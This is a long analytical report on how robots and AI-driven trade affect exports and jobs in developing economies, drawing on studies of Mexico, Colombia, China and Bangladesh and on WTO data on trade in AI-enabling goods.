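The trade results are more puzzling, because exports to the United States fell mainly in the primary sector, which includes farming and mining. A robot in an American factory doesn't compete with a Colombian mine, so part of this decline may have another cause, such as lower American oil imports. Outside the primary sector, exports of finished goods fell, but exports of parts and materials did not change detectably. Earnings also fell clearly where industries exported finished goods, but there was no statistically reliable loss where they exported inputs. A study of Brazil by Stemmler, which Faber cites, also traces lost factory jobs to lower exports of finished goods.

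The evidence on China, the largest target, is less detailed. *Global Production Automation and China's Export Adjustment* (2026) uses customs data from 2010 to 2016 for each industry in each Chinese city. It finds that robots in developed countries left China's exports lower than they would otherwise have been, though exports may still have grown, and made it harder for Chinese firms to enter new markets. These effects were greater in industries with low trade costs and many robots. Robots in countries that compete with China and have similar resources had no significant effect.

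### Reshoring in the trade statistics

Rich countries' imports of parts and materials from developing countries grew fast and then stopped growing. Developing countries' share of all the inputs used in rich countries almost tripled between 2000 and 2007 and has been falling since 2011, according to *Global value chains in a world of uncertainty and automation* (Faber, Kilic and colleagues, 2025). Robots may have contributed, but they are not the only explanation. Stapleton points out that Chinese exporters began to make more of their own parts and that governments raised trade barriers after the financial crisis. Firms may also have offshored too much and then cut back.

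In *Robots, reshoring, and the lot of low-skilled workers* (2021), Krenz, Prettner and Strulik measured reshoring as a rise in the inputs an industry buys at home relative to those it buys abroad. Across 43 countries and nine manufacturing sectors, one more robot per 1,000 workers was associated with 3.5% more reshoring. In an earlier version, they estimated a causal effect of 2.5%, using robots in countries with a similar mix of industries as the instrument. Reshoring raised wages and employment for professionals in the rich countries, but not for workers in routine elementary jobs.

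Their explanation is similar to the break-even wage argument. In the World Economic Forum's *Industrial robots are bringing jobs back home, but not for low-skilled workers* (2019), they add that better robots bring production home whatever the tariff.

The ratio of domestic to foreign inputs is a weak measure of reshoring because it can rise without any factory moving. Suppose an industry buys $80 of parts at home and $20 abroad, and the foreign parts become 10% cheaper. It now spends $18 abroad for the same parts, so the ratio rises from 4 to 4.44. This counts as 11% reshoring, although every part still comes from the same place.

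Nguyen's *Automation Adoption and Reshoring* finds the opposite with a measure that counts finished goods as well as inputs, using data for 60 countries and 35 industries from 2008 to 2019. More automation was associated with less reshoring, by about 0.28% for each additional 1% of automation in the years up to 2013. But Nguyen's measure of automation includes computers and 3D printing, service industries account for most of the result, and the effect in manufacturing is small. Nguyen also concedes that the causal claim is open to question.

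### Where robots raised imports

Bastos, Artuc and Rijkers (2020), in *Robots, Tasks, and Trade*, found the strongest evidence of gains. They examined trade from 1995 to 2015 between 26 members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and 181 countries outside it. When an industry in a rich country used 10% more robots, it imported 6.1% more from the non-OECD countries and exported 11.8% more to them. Most of the extra imports were parts and components, as the expansion effect would predict.

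However, low- and middle-income countries' imports rose more than their exports. A country that had sold $100 and bought $100 in an industry would now sell $106.10 and buy $111.80. Cheaper machines from abroad help the firms and households that buy them but hurt local factories that make the same thing. In trade with richer countries outside the OECD, imports rose as strongly as exports.

The instrument for robot adoption multiplies three numbers: a country's initial income per person, the share of the industry's working hours that robots could in principle take over, and the world's stock of robots. As robots become cheaper, industries with many replaceable jobs in high-wage countries should adopt them first. But these industries also had the most to gain from moving work abroad, and offshoring was becoming easier in the same years. Some of the rise in imports may therefore have come from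 offshoring that would have happened without robots. Using robots in countries with similar incomes as a second instrument gave much the same result, but those countries had the same incentive to offshore.

Faber adds that the rise in imports disappears when Bastos and colleagues look at the United States alone.

They also simulated what would happen if the cost of a robot's work kept falling, from 59 to 5 on a scale where a worker in the rich countries earns 39.5 and one in the poorer countries 5.7. Wages in the rich countries first fell and later recovered. People in the poorer countries probably became better off, because goods were cheaper and the rich countries needed more of their inputs. The simulation assumes that workers who lose their jobs can move freely to other industries, which a laid-off machine operator in northern Mexico can't count on.

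Firm records show how robots can raise imports. Stapleton and Webb (2021), in *Automation, trade and multinational activity*, used a yearly survey of Spanish manufacturers from 1990 to 2016. In 2014, the third of firms that used robots accounted for 72% of exports. To build their instrument, Stapleton and Webb matched the tasks described in robot patents to the tasks of each occupation, then worked out how many of the matching jobs each industry and region had in 1981. Most robot research happens outside Spain, so a Spanish firm had little influence on which of its jobs became replaceable.

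Robots led Spanish firms to import more from lower-income countries and to open more subsidiaries there, but the effect depended on what the firm had done before.

- Firms that had not yet offshored work to lower-income countries often began to do so. Robots had lowered their costs and raised their profits, so they could now afford the one-time expense of setting up abroad.
- Firms that already imported heavily from lower-income countries bought about as much as before, but those countries' share of their imports fell.

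The first result is good news for an exporter hoping to attract new customers, but a country whose customers have already offshored should worry about the second.

### Why the results differ

| Study | Exporters and years | What it compares | Result for exporters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faber | Mexico, 1990–2015 | Local areas | About 270,000 fewer jobs |
| Artuc and colleagues | Mexico, 2004–2014 | Local areas | Slower export growth, no overall change in jobs |
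| Kugler and colleagues | Colombia, 2009–2016 | Workers | Earnings 1.4% lower |
| *Global Production Automation and China's Export Adjustment* | China, 2010–2016 | Industries in each city | Lower exports |
| Bastos and colleagues | 181 countries, 1995–2015 | Industries in rich countries | More sales to rich countries, even more purchases from them |
| Stapleton and Webb | Spain's lower-income suppliers, 1990–2016 | Firms | More sales, mostly to firms new to offshoring |

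Several of these results fit together once parts are separated from finished goods. Robots in Mexico's main market threatened the maquiladoras' work of assembling finished goods. The gains that Bastos and colleagues measured came mainly from parts. An exporter can sell more wiring and fewer finished appliances at the same time.

The Mexican and Spanish cases also differed in how much work firms had moved abroad before they bought robots. American firms had been sending assembly work to Mexico since the 1960s, so by 2000 robots could bring a lot of it back to the United States. Many Spanish firms bought robots before they had moved any work abroad, so their robots replaced Spanish workers.

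Studies of individual firms can also overstate how much robots raise imports, because they can miss losses at competing firms. Suppose three firms each import $100 of parts. One buys robots, wins customers from the other two and raises its imports to $120, while theirs fall to $85 each. A study of the firm with robots would show a 20% gain, although total imports fell from $300 to $290. Stapleton and Webb raise this possibility themselves, since the Spanish firms without robots bought a larger share of their imports from lower-income countries. Comparisons between local areas have the opposite bias, because they miss gains that reach every area.

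The estimated effect also depends on the years studied. In Mexico there was no effect in the 1990s, so a study that covers more early years will find a smaller effect.

In the World Bank's *The shifting landscape of global manufacturing*, Lopez-Acevedo and Abreha conclude that automation reduced demand for developing countries' exports, as well as workers' employment and earnings, especially in places with strong export ties. This conclusion fits the evidence from Mexico. The evidence on parts suppliers suggests the opposite, and the 2025 revision casts doubt on the Colombian job losses.

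### Uncertainty, tariffs and announcements

Robots can also give firms an alternative when a foreign supplier becomes risky. Faber, Kilic and colleagues tested this idea with data on 18 developed and 17 developing countries from 2000 to 2014. They measured uncertainty by how often the word "uncertain" and its variants appear in the Economist Intelligence Unit's country reports, and each industry's exposure by where it bought its inputs in 2000.

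When uncertainty rose in supplier countries by one standard deviation, a typical-sized shock, industries whose work suits robots raised their use of domestic inputs relative to imported ones by about 7%. Other industries did not respond. The result held in an analysis limited to shocks with a clear local cause, such as Brazil's Petrobras corruption scandal. There was no clear sign that firms moved to nearby countries or spread their orders more widely.

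This is limited evidence that factories returned to rich countries. The ratio rose because firms bought about 10% less from developing countries, while their purchases from domestic suppliers did not increase. The firms may have made the parts themselves, as the researchers suggest, or they may have used fewer parts. The study also sorts industries by how replaceable their jobs were in 1980 and does not observe whether a given industry in a given country had bought robots.

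The tariffs that the United States raised in 2025 create a different kind of uncertainty, which comes from the buyer's government. Brands that doubt their suppliers have a reason to bring work home, but they also have a reason to wait if they doubt the tariffs will last. The data in all of the studies above end between 2014 and 2019, so they can't show which reaction is stronger.

The American tariffs that began in 2018 mainly moved orders from some exporting countries to others. According to a World Bank article, American imports from China fell sharply between 2017 and 2023, while Mexico, Vietnam and Bangladesh gained market share. The article also estimates that a 1% increase in tariffs cuts total American trade by about 7.25%. Less trade doesn't necessarily mean more American production, because buyers can also go without. Evidence of reshoring would be American factories making more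 of the goods that used to be imported.

Company announcements are much weaker evidence. *Have Robots Grounded the Flying Geese*, a World Bank study, lists several from the 2010s, including a plan by Foxconn, the maker of iPhones, to spend $40 million on a factory with advanced robots in Pennsylvania. In such announcements, firms give their planned spending and often their planned hiring, but not what the plant will produce or whether they will order less from abroad.

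Even when a company has moved production, it can be hard to attribute the move to robots. Kugler and colleagues cite Group Phoenix, a packaging company that moved work from Colombia to Virginia in 2016, investing $48.7 million and creating 145 jobs, or about $336,000 per job. Virginia's governor credited a local manufacturing hub. The example comes from the Reshoring Initiative, which helps American companies bring production back and so has an interest in publicizing successes.

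Reshoring announcements also continue to be cited after the factories close. Nine months after Adidas announced the closure of its Speedfactories, Faber's paper still presented them as a leading example of reshoring, with 160 workers making 500,000 pairs of shoes a year.

Trade and employment figures for 2025 and 2026 are a better guide than announcements, but they will probably show changes of supplier first. A brand can switch between existing factories within months, while an automated plant takes years to build, staff and get running well.

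### From fixed robots to AI-driven ones

Most of these studies measure what happened as firms installed more robots of a limited kind, which resembles a faster adoption pace in rich countries. Parts suppliers gained from these robots, which could not make their parts. A faster frontier pace would change what robots can do, which means a higher s in the formula for imported work. The old results are a poor guide to that change, because the output growth that suppliers need rises much faster than s does.

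Bastos and colleagues assumed that robots could never do more than half of the tasks in the industries that use them. They also tried a limit of 80% and reached the same broad conclusions. Both limits leave a fixed share of the work for people, but AI-driven robots might keep reducing that share. Stapleton and Webb come closer to measuring new abilities, since they use patents to track what robots became able to do. But the jobs most exposed to those patents were moving materials and tending machines, which are very different from threading a cable into a phone or sewing a collar.

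Past studies offer clothing exporters little reassurance because they mostly measured robots in car, plastics and metal plants. In the Spanish survey, textiles and clothing were among the least automated industries, along with footwear and printing. If the studies had found no harm to Bangladesh, that would have shown only that there were hardly any sewing robots.

In *Automation-induced reshoring and potential implications for developing economies*, Nii-Aponsah, Verspagen and Mohnen (2023) used trade data and data on adult skills to build a simulation in which each country specializes in what it makes relatively cheaply. In their scenarios, lower-income Asia loses the most production when automation lowers costs in the advanced economies. Nobody has observed these losses.

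Better robots could also weaken one reason for placing them in rich countries. Installing and programming a robot has typically cost another 40–150% of its purchase price, and Faber argues that firms put robots in the United States partly because the specialists who do this work were easier to find there than in Mexico. A robot that learns a new task from a few demonstrations would need fewer of these specialists, so Mexican plants could install it almost as easily as American ones.

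## Robots inside the export economies, with China in the lead

Robots in the United States reduced factory employment in Mexico, but most of the world's new robots now go to China. Chinese factories sell to the same foreign buyers as factories in Bangladesh, Cambodia or Vietnam, so automation in China may hurt these countries more than automation in the United States or Germany.

In the invented shirt example, a robot cell makes a shirt near the buyer for $1.20. In an exporting country where the cell's staff earn a fifth as much, the shirt costs $1.02 including freight. A country that sews by hand and pays $1.60 an hour delivers a shirt for $1.10, so it would keep its orders against the robot near the buyer but lose them to the robot in the rival exporting country. The wage at which hand sewing matches the robot's cost falls from $1.80 to $1.44 an hour.

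The rival also has its customers, cloth suppliers and ports in place. A tariff on all imported shirts would not help the country that sews by hand, since both exporters would pay it. Only a tariff aimed at the automated country would help, and only in the market that imposes it.

Direct evidence on this rivalry is scarce. The customs study of China described earlier found that robots in countries with similar resources had no significant effect on China's exports. But its data end in 2016, and it did not test how China's robots affected poorer exporters.

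### Where the new robots go

Factories worldwide installed more than 600,000 industrial robots in 2025, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*, a summary of the trade body's 2026 report.

| Country | Robots installed in 2025 | Change from 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| China | 354,000 | +20% |
| United States | almost 38,500 | +12% |
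| Japan | 36,219 | −19% |
| South Korea | 30,000 | −1% |
| Germany | under 25,000 | −8% |
| India | almost 10,500 | +15% |
| Mexico | under 5,200 | −7% |
| Brazil | almost 4,300 | +38% |

China's share of the world's robot installations rose from 54% in 2024 to 59% in 2025. India's installations have grown by 27% a year since 2020, but China still installs as many robots in eleven days as India does in a year.

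China had 2,027,000 robots at work in 2024, twice as many as three years earlier, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *China Tops World Record of 2 Million Factory Robots* (2025). Robots installed in 2025 brought the total to at most 2.4 million, a little under half of the world's five million. The total is lower if factories scrapped old robots that year.

It is harder to say how automated the average Chinese factory is. *Is China Leading the Robotics Revolution?* (Grant-Chapman, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives two figures, 166 and 470 robots per 10,000 workers. Given China's two million robots, the lower figure implies about 120 million factory workers and the higher one about 43 million, so the two are probably based on different counts of the workforce. The United States, at 295, falls between the two Chinese figures, and South Korea, at 1,220, is far above both.

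Most of the robots installed in China don't make the goods that poor countries export. Electronics plants installed 96,400 in 2025, carmakers 78,900, and metal and machinery firms 78,700, according to Xinhua's *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026). About 100,000 went to all other industries, including food, plastics and furniture. Textile firms installed 29% more robots in 2024 than in 2023, though from a small base, and Chinese companies reportedly supplied all of them.

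Other exporters can buy the same machines. China's share of the world's robot exports rose from 5.9% in 2020 to 16.7% in 2024, and Southeast Asia is one of its largest markets. Grant-Chapman and colleagues cite an estimate that materials for a robot arm cost less than half as much in China as in the United States.

### The Chang'an plant in Chongqing

The carmaker Chang'an opened a plant in Chongqing in October 2024 that has become the standard example of Chinese automation. It has more than 1,400 robots and 650 driverless carts, and can make a car every 60 seconds, according to CQNEWS's *Changan Auto's Digital Intelligent Factory unveiled* (2024). Its designers planned for 280,000 cars a year, which would take about 16 hours a day for 290 days at that rate, so the plant could make more if it had the orders.

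Some accounts call Changan's plant a "dark factory", one so automated that it could run with the lights off. When the plant opened, CQNEWS described this as a future goal, and only for key parts of the plant. Between 2,000 and 3,000 people worked there in 2025, depending on the season, according to Wheels.ph's *Changan's Digital Intelligent Factory* (2025).

Grant-Chapman and colleagues write that the plant makes cars for 20% less than traditional methods, but they give no source. Drawing on company officials, Chen (2024) reported that February, in *Changan Unveils Innovative Integrated Virtual and Physical Factory Model*, that the plant's digital systems would cut costs by about 20% once mass production started. The figure seems to be a company forecast that was later reported as a result, without any published measurement.

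The 20% saving also can't plausibly apply to the whole cost of a car. If a car costs an assumed 150,000 yuan to make, the saving would be 30,000 yuan a car, or 8.4 billion yuan a year at full output, which would almost repay the 10 billion yuan plant in its first year. If the saving came from labor and a worker costs 100,000 yuan a year, the plant would need 84,000 fewer workers. Steel, batteries and bought-in parts make up most of a car's cost, and welding robots don't make them cheaper. A 20% cut in the cost of running the plant is believable, but it would lower the car's price by much less.

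The plant does show why cheap labor counts for little once a factory is this automated. At the same assumed pay, 2,500 workers cost about 900 yuan a car. If Chang'an can borrow the 10 billion yuan at 3% and a firm in a poorer country has to pay 12%, interest costs Chang'an about 1,100 yuan a car and the other firm about 4,300. The other firm's cars would be more expensive to make even if it paid its workers nothing. Grant-Chapman and colleagues argue more generally that as automation spreads, the cost of capital may matter more than wages in deciding where factories go, and that this favors China.

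### Is China giving up labor-intensive goods?

In the flying-geese pattern, China should by now be leaving clothing, shoes, furniture and simple assembly to poorer countries. Grant-Chapman and colleagues believe automation has helped it keep these industries, naming textiles and furniture, though they offer no trade figures for either. Yang (2026), in *Blue-collar workers propelled China's rise. Their jobs are vanishing*, similarly reports that Beijing heavily subsidized factory automation from the mid-2010s and that Chinese goods stayed cheap enough to compete with those of India and Vietnam.

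Clothing offers the clearest test. World Trade Organization statistics put the main exporters' shares of the world's clothing exports at roughly these levels:

| | 2010 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| China | 37% | 32% |
| Bangladesh | 4% | 8% |
| Vietnam | 3% | 6% |
| India | 3% | 3% |
| Cambodia | 1% | 2% |

China has slowly given up some of the clothing market. Its clothing exports still grew over these years, from about $130 billion to about $180 billion, because the world bought more clothes. Bangladesh and Vietnam doubled their shares, but China still sold four times as much as Bangladesh. Each percentage point of the market was worth almost $6 billion in 2022, so the share China keeps matters a great deal to countries hoping to follow Bangladesh.

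Robots can't explain much of China's strong position in the clothing industry up to 2022, because sewing robots were barely on sale and textile firms had few robots of any kind. Suppliers, ports and better conventional machinery are likelier reasons. If robots now start to sew well, they will strengthen that position.

Trends in other goods are more mixed. Hanson (2024) told a commission of the US Congress that China had added phones, solar panels and electric cars to its older exports. Footwear and furniture can therefore shrink as a share of its exports without falling in value. Toy shipments rose only 1.5% in early 2026, to $5.1 billion, according to Trade Data Monitor. China's total exports rose 17.6% in the first half of the year, according to Fortune (2026).

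Some toy factories are simply closing. Everwin Toys, which employed about 2,000 people in Dongguan, a factory city in Guangdong province, shut after its revenue fell by more than 40%, He Huifeng reports in *China's tech transformation is putting the 'world's factory' in a tough spot*. The company blamed weak demand for toys and changes in the world economy.

Some phone assembly is also leaving China. One worker in Yang's article, who assembled iPhones for Foxconn on and off for 15 years, describes a "mass exodus" from its Zhengzhou plant around 2024 as the company moved production to India. People still do most of the steps in assembling a phone, and so far China seems to be losing ground in manual work like this while holding on better to work done largely by machines, such as weaving cloth. Better robots would reduce the amount of work that has to be done by hand.

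### Who gains and who loses inside China

Chinese workers have competed with robots in their own cities for more than a decade. In *How Do Workers Adjust to Robots?*, Giuntella, Lu and Wang (2024) used a national household survey to follow the same people from 2010 to 2016. They calculated each city's exposure to robots much as Faber did for Mexican areas, again using robots in nine European countries as the instrument, but they counted the robots in China's own factories.

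In a city with exposure one standard deviation higher:

- People were 5 percentage points less likely to have a job, a fall of about 7%.
- Those who kept working earned 8% less an hour and worked 8% more hours, so their yearly earnings barely changed.
- Men, workers with little schooling, and people in middle age or older lost the most.
- Older workers retired earlier, and younger ones took more technical training.

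A survey of yearly pay alone would have missed the second effect. These workers kept their incomes by working longer.

Like Faber's comparison of areas, the study misses gains that the whole country shared. It also covers only the years up to 2016, when Chinese factories installed 96,500 robots, just over a quarter of the 2025 number.

Giuntella and colleagues repeat a larger claim, from a report that Zhejiang province replaced two million workers with robots between 2013 and 2015. China's annual installations were still rising towards their 2016 level, so the country can't have installed more than about 290,000 robots in those three years. Even if every one had gone to Zhejiang, each would have had to replace about seven people. Either simpler machines replaced most of those two million workers, or the number is wrong.

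Robots may also have protected some jobs when exports faltered. China's factory exports grew by 30% in 2010 and shrank by 7% in 2016. *Can Robotization Save Jobs from Slowbalization?*, a working paper by Ma, Yu and Zhang (2025), compared prefectures (units roughly the size of a city and its surroundings) that had bought many imported robots early on with those that had bought few. When exports slowed by the same amount, employment held up better in the prefectures with more robots. The difference between a prefecture at the 75th percentile of robot use and one at the 25th was about 0.16 percentage points.

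That does not contradict the losses Giuntella and colleagues found, because robots can lower employment in general and still reduce the harm when foreign orders fall. The benefit is small, though, and it came from firms with robots selling more in the home market instead of exporting. A Cambodian factory has no home market of that size. The extra hiring also favored managers with college degrees, who were not the people losing assembly jobs.

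### Guangdong in the 2026 export boom

Guangdong is China's largest exporting province and its oldest center of assembly work. In the first two months of 2026, China's exports surged while jobs in Guangdong disappeared and pay fell, according to OODA Loop's *AI and Robots Are Increasingly Fueling China's Export Boom*, a summary of a Bloomberg report. In Guangzhou, the provincial capital, dozens of middle-aged day laborers waited for factory agents to offer them work, and some had gone months without pay.

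Much of the export boom required few additional workers. Fortune links the rise in tech exports to AI-driven demand for chips and other electronics. A factory that sells the same number of chips at a higher price increases the value of its exports without hiring anyone.

Exporters with more orders did not always make more money. *Why factories in southern China are feeling the squeeze* (He Huifeng, 2026) reports that electronics firms in the Pearl River Delta, Guangdong's industrial heartland, blamed more expensive materials, harsher payment terms and price wars, and warned that this could hold back hiring.

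Robots account for part of the loss. An engineer in Foshan, Guangdong, whose company maintains robot lines, told Sixth Tone that automating a line always cuts its workforce by about 15%. But the workers Yang interviewed also describe factories moving abroad and a collapse in house building. More than 14 million people left construction between 2021 and 2025, and many of them were competing with former factory workers for odd jobs. The number of gig workers, who deliver meals or take day work without a permanent contract, is expected to rise from 280 million in 2025 to 320 million in 2026.

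However, official figures show that average pay in state firms and public bodies rose in most of the 19 provinces and other regions that had published data for 2025, with manufacturing leading the increases, the South Korean newspaper ETNews reported in July 2026. The figures leave out private firms, which employ most assembly workers.

Average pay can also rise because the lowest-paid workers lose their jobs. If a factory has eight assemblers earning 5,000 yuan a month and two engineers earning 12,000, the average is 6,400. If it replaces four assemblers with robots, the average rises to 7,333, although nobody has had a raise. The interviews are biased the other way, since reporters looking for displaced workers will find them. Both accounts are probably right about the people they cover. Engineers and skilled technicians in advanced plants are gaining, while assemblers over 40 are losing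 secure work.

### Bangladesh and the jobs "at risk"

Clothing accounts for more than four fifths of Bangladesh's export income, and the industry employs about four million people, most of them women. By some forecasts, automation threatens 40 to 60 percent of these jobs, or 1.6 to 2.4 million.

Nothing on that scale has happened yet. Garment exports grew from about $25 billion in the 2015 fiscal year to about $39 billion in 2025, while the industry association's employment figure stayed at about four million. That figure is so round and steady that the association is probably repeating an old estimate, and employment could have risen or fallen moderately. Still, it suggests that exports can grow by half without adding many jobs. Part of the growth was inflation, and part was probably higher output per worker.

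Forecasts of jobs at risk usually start from a list of occupations. Researchers judge which ones a machine could do, then count the people who do them. The 2013 method that gave sewing-machine operators an 89% risk works this way, and it would put most of Bangladesh's garment workers at risk because most of them sew. A forecaster who arrives at 40 or 60 percent instead has to assume how many factories will buy the machines and by when.

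Giuntella and colleagues cite a 2016 estimate that 77% of Chinese jobs were highly susceptible to automation. They themselves measured a 7% fall in employment for a large difference in exposure to robots, which is an observed change rather than an estimate of how many jobs could be automated.

For a garment industry, the number of jobs is

exports ÷ exports per worker

so jobs disappear when output per worker grows faster than orders. With flat orders, losing 60% of jobs would take a rise in output per worker to 2.5 times its present level. If orders grew by 4% a year for 15 years, it would take a rise to 4.5 times. A loss of 40% would take a rise to three times.

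Bangladeshi factories have little reason to automate that fast. If a sewing worker costs 1,000 yuan a month (an assumed figure, roughly $140), the Aini sewing robot would take ten years to pay for itself, even if it replaced the two and a half workers its maker claims. Bangladesh is therefore more likely to lose jobs because orders move to automated plants elsewhere than because its own factories automate.

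The Shengtai shirt line in China shows roughly how close that is. The calculation below assumes that the old crew of 40 also made 1,000 shirts a day, that everyone works 26 days a month, and that the robots last five years. It leaves out repairs, interest, and the cutting and delivery equipment, so it understates the cost of the robots.

| Who sews the shirt | Cost of sewing one shirt, in yuan |
|---|---|
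| China, 40 workers | 7.9 |
| China, 12 workers and seven robots | 3.8 |
| China, the same robot line at twice the speed | 1.9 |
| Bangladesh, 40 workers as fast as the Chinese crew | 1.5 |
| Bangladesh, workers half as fast | 3.1 |

On these assumptions, the robots have already cut China's cost per shirt by about half. Bangladesh still sews more cheaply, but if its workers are half as fast, its cost advantage has shrunk from almost five yuan to less than one. Bangladesh also imports much of its cloth, which adds freight and weeks of delay that a Chinese factory avoids.

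Doubling the speed of the robot line would put China ahead of the slower Bangladeshi crew but not the faster one. Bangladesh's jobs therefore depend partly on how many minutes a worker needs to make a shirt, which its own factories control. Better layouts, training and cheaper machines such as Jack's self-adjusting sewing machine could cut that time, but a factory that doubles its speed needs twice the orders to keep everyone employed.

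## The exports AI adds and the exports it removes

Bangladesh could lose orders to AI-driven machines. Factories in Malaysia, Mexico, Thailand and Vietnam are filling orders that come from companies' heavy spending on AI data centers. The Philippines and India export office work, and generative AI can do part of it.

### From a data center to a factory order

When a cloud company builds a data center for AI, it orders thousands of servers, computers that store data and run calculations for many users at once. The server maker then orders processors, memory chips, circuit boards and power supplies, and its suppliers order wafers, chemicals and machine tools. The data center also needs switches and cables to connect the servers, transformers, and a lot of cooling equipment, because AI processors run hot. AI-enabling goods are the traded goods in this chain that are needed to build and run AI.

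| Stage | Where much of it happens |
|---|---|
| Designing processors | United States |
| Making advanced processors | Taiwan |
| Making memory chips | South Korea |
| Testing and packaging chips | Taiwan, China, Malaysia |
| Assembling servers | Taiwan, China, Mexico, increasingly Thailand and Vietnam |
| Circuit boards, cables, cooling and power equipment | China, Thailand, Vietnam, Mexico |

Poorer countries work mostly in testing, assembly and parts. Some also sell the copper and other minerals that go into chips and wiring, but mines create few factory jobs.

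AI-enabling goods rose from about 13% of world trade in 2023 to nearly 17% by the end of 2025, according to the World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026). Low- and middle-income countries supplied about a third of these exports, or 39% under a narrower definition from the US Federal Reserve. China was the group's largest exporter of these goods in 2025, followed by Mexico, Malaysia, Vietnam and Thailand. Without China, the group's share is much smaller.

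The World Trade Organization (WTO) values 2025 trade in AI-enabling goods at $4.18 trillion, 21.9% more than in 2024. These goods made up one sixth of world goods trade but 42% of its growth that year, according to the WTO's *Global Trade Outlook and Statistics* (2026). Asia accounts for 62% of the trade in these goods and North America for 16%.

These figures overstate how much AI itself has added. Part of the rise was a recovery from weak demand for electronics in 2022 and 2023. The WTO also identifies AI-enabling goods by their customs codes, which don't show whether a chip ends up in a data center or a washing machine. And trade statistics count a part every time it crosses a border. Suppose Taiwan ships a chip to Malaysia for $20,000, Malaysia packages it and ships it to Mexico for $22,000, and Mexico puts it in a server that it sells to an American company for $30,000. The statistics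 record $72,000 of trade for a $30,000 server.

Spending on AI indicates roughly how large the overstatement is. *押宝AI爆发式增长，WTO首席经济学家解析关税为何对全球贸易冲击有限？* (冯, 2026) cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that American cloud companies will put between $725 billion and $765 billion into AI facilities and equipment in 2026. The United States accounts for two thirds to three quarters of world spending, so the world total would be roughly $1.0 to $1.15 trillion. That is about a quarter of the 2025 trade in AI-enabling goods, and some of the spending is on land and buildings.

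### The 2026 boom

In March 2026 the WTO expected this trade to slow, because it had already grown so much and buyers would eventually have enough equipment. Keaten (2026) reports in *WTO raises merchandise trade growth forecast to 3.9%* that it instead grew 67% by value in the first half of the year. It accounted for 47% of the growth in world goods trade, and the WTO raised its forecast for 2026 growth in the volume of goods trade from 1.9% to 3.9%, despite the war in the Middle East.

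The new figures aren't comparable with the March series. In October the WTO put the 2025 growth of AI-enabling goods at 31%, not 21.9%, and their share of goods trade at less than 15%, according to The Point's *AI-enabling goods drive global trade growth as trade shifts across regions* (2026). The share can't have fallen from nearly 17% to below 15% while these goods grew more than four times as fast as trade overall. The WTO seems to have used a narrower list of goods or a different method, so adding 67% to the $4.18 trillion would be a mistake.

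Some of the growth also comes from higher prices. The value of world goods trade rose 15% in the first half of 2026, but its volume rose only 3.5%. No volume figures exist for AI-enabling goods alone, according to Xinhua's *WTO says global goods trade growth exceeds expectations in Q1* (2026). The same report attributes much of Asia's trade growth to AI-enabling goods moving between Asian countries, where the repeated counting is heaviest.

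### How much of the export value stays at home

To find how much of an export's price is domestic value added, subtract the imported parts, and then the imported materials inside whatever the factory buys locally:

domestic value added = export value − imported parts − imported content of local purchases

A hypothetical plant in Mexico exports $100 million of AI servers a year. It imports $88 million of processors, memory and boards. It buys $6 million of casings, electricity and transport from Mexican firms, which import $2 million of metal and fuel to supply them. The plant pays $2 million in wages, and the remaining $4 million covers profit, taxes and wear on the machinery. Domestic value added is 100 − 88 − 2, or $10 million.

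| Invented example | Servers | Shirts |
|---|---|---|
| Export value | $100 million | $100 million |
| Imported parts or cloth | $88 million | $38 million |
| Imported content of local purchases | $2 million | $2 million |
| Domestic value added | $10 million | $60 million |
| Factory wages | $2 million | $25 million |
| Factory jobs at $8,000 a year | 250 | 3,125 |

A country would have to export $600 million of these servers to earn what it earns from $100 million of shirts, and even then it would have half as many factory jobs.

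Rising chip prices widen the gap between export figures and income. If the imported parts in the server example become $67 million more expensive, exports rise from $100 million to $167 million. This 67% growth matches the WTO's figure for the first half of 2026, but the plant makes the same number of servers and Mexico still earns $10 million.

AI servers are an extreme case because the processors make up so much of the price. Testing and packaging chips keeps more of the export's value in the exporting country, and making the chips keeps much more. Public statistics for Vietnam, Malaysia and Mexico don't separate out AI goods, so the figures below cover all exports or all electronics. They are rough and date from the early to mid-2020s. The first row uses OECD estimates for years around 2020.

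| | Vietnam | Malaysia | Mexico |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all export value earned at home | About half | About two thirds | About two thirds |
| Electronics workers | Over 1 million | Over half a million | Several hundred thousand |
| Share of exports sold to the United States | About 30% | About 15% | Over 80% |

The domestic share of export value is lower in electronics than in exports overall. Well over half the value of Vietnam's electronics exports comes from abroad, much of it from South Korea and China, and foreign companies such as Samsung own the largest plants. The job numbers are also upper limits, because they include workers who assemble televisions as well as those who assemble server boards. Malaysia probably gains the most from each dollar of AI-related exports, because it has tested and packaged chips since the 1970s and has local firms that supply the industry.

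### If AI investment falls

These exporters earn money when companies build data centers. If companies stopped building and only ran the ones they had, AI use could grow every year while orders for servers collapsed.

AI's boost to trade can fade even if orders don't fall. The value of world trade grew by 15% in the first half of 2026, and AI-enabling goods accounted for 47% of that growth, or about 7 percentage points. 冯 reports that market analysts expect AI capital spending to grow by 10 to 20% in 2027. If trade in AI-enabling goods grows at that rate, and these goods are about 15% of all trade, they will add only 1.5 to 3 points. Robert Staiger, the WTO's chief economist, has warned that any slowdown in AI investment could slow trade too, though he saw no sign of one in October's order data.

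An actual fall would do less damage to assemblers than the export figures suggest. If orders for the invented plant's servers drop by 30%, Mexico exports $30 million less but also imports $27 million less, so it loses $3 million of income. For a whole economy, the direct loss is

AI exports as a share of national income × share that stays at home × fall in orders

If a country's AI exports equal 20% of national income and 30% of their value stays in the country, a 30% fall in orders cuts national income by 1.8%. Without subtracting the imported parts, the estimate would be 6%. The actual loss would be somewhat larger than 1.8%, because laid-off workers spend less. Taiwan and South Korea would lose far more per dollar of lost exports, because they make the expensive parts.

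### If the United States taxes AI goods

So far, the new American tariffs have mostly spared AI-enabling goods such as chips and data transmission equipment, according to the WTO's March report. American imports of AI-enabling goods grew 38.3% in 2025, while all other goods imports shrank 1.2%, even though importers rushed goods in early in the year to beat the tariffs. Imports of clothing, textiles, toys and furniture all fell. The tariffs have therefore favored chip exporters such as Malaysia over clothing exporters such as Bangladesh.

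Washington can withdraw an exemption at any time, and a tariff does more harm where little value stays at home. Customs charges the tariff on the full price of the product, including the imported parts. If rivals don't face the tariff and the exporter has to absorb it, the burden on what the country actually earns is

tariff rate ÷ share of the price earned at home

A 10% tariff takes a sixth of the value added in the invented shirts but all of it in the servers, so server assembly would have to move. If every supplier faces the same tariff, American buyers will pay most of it, because they can't quickly make the servers themselves.

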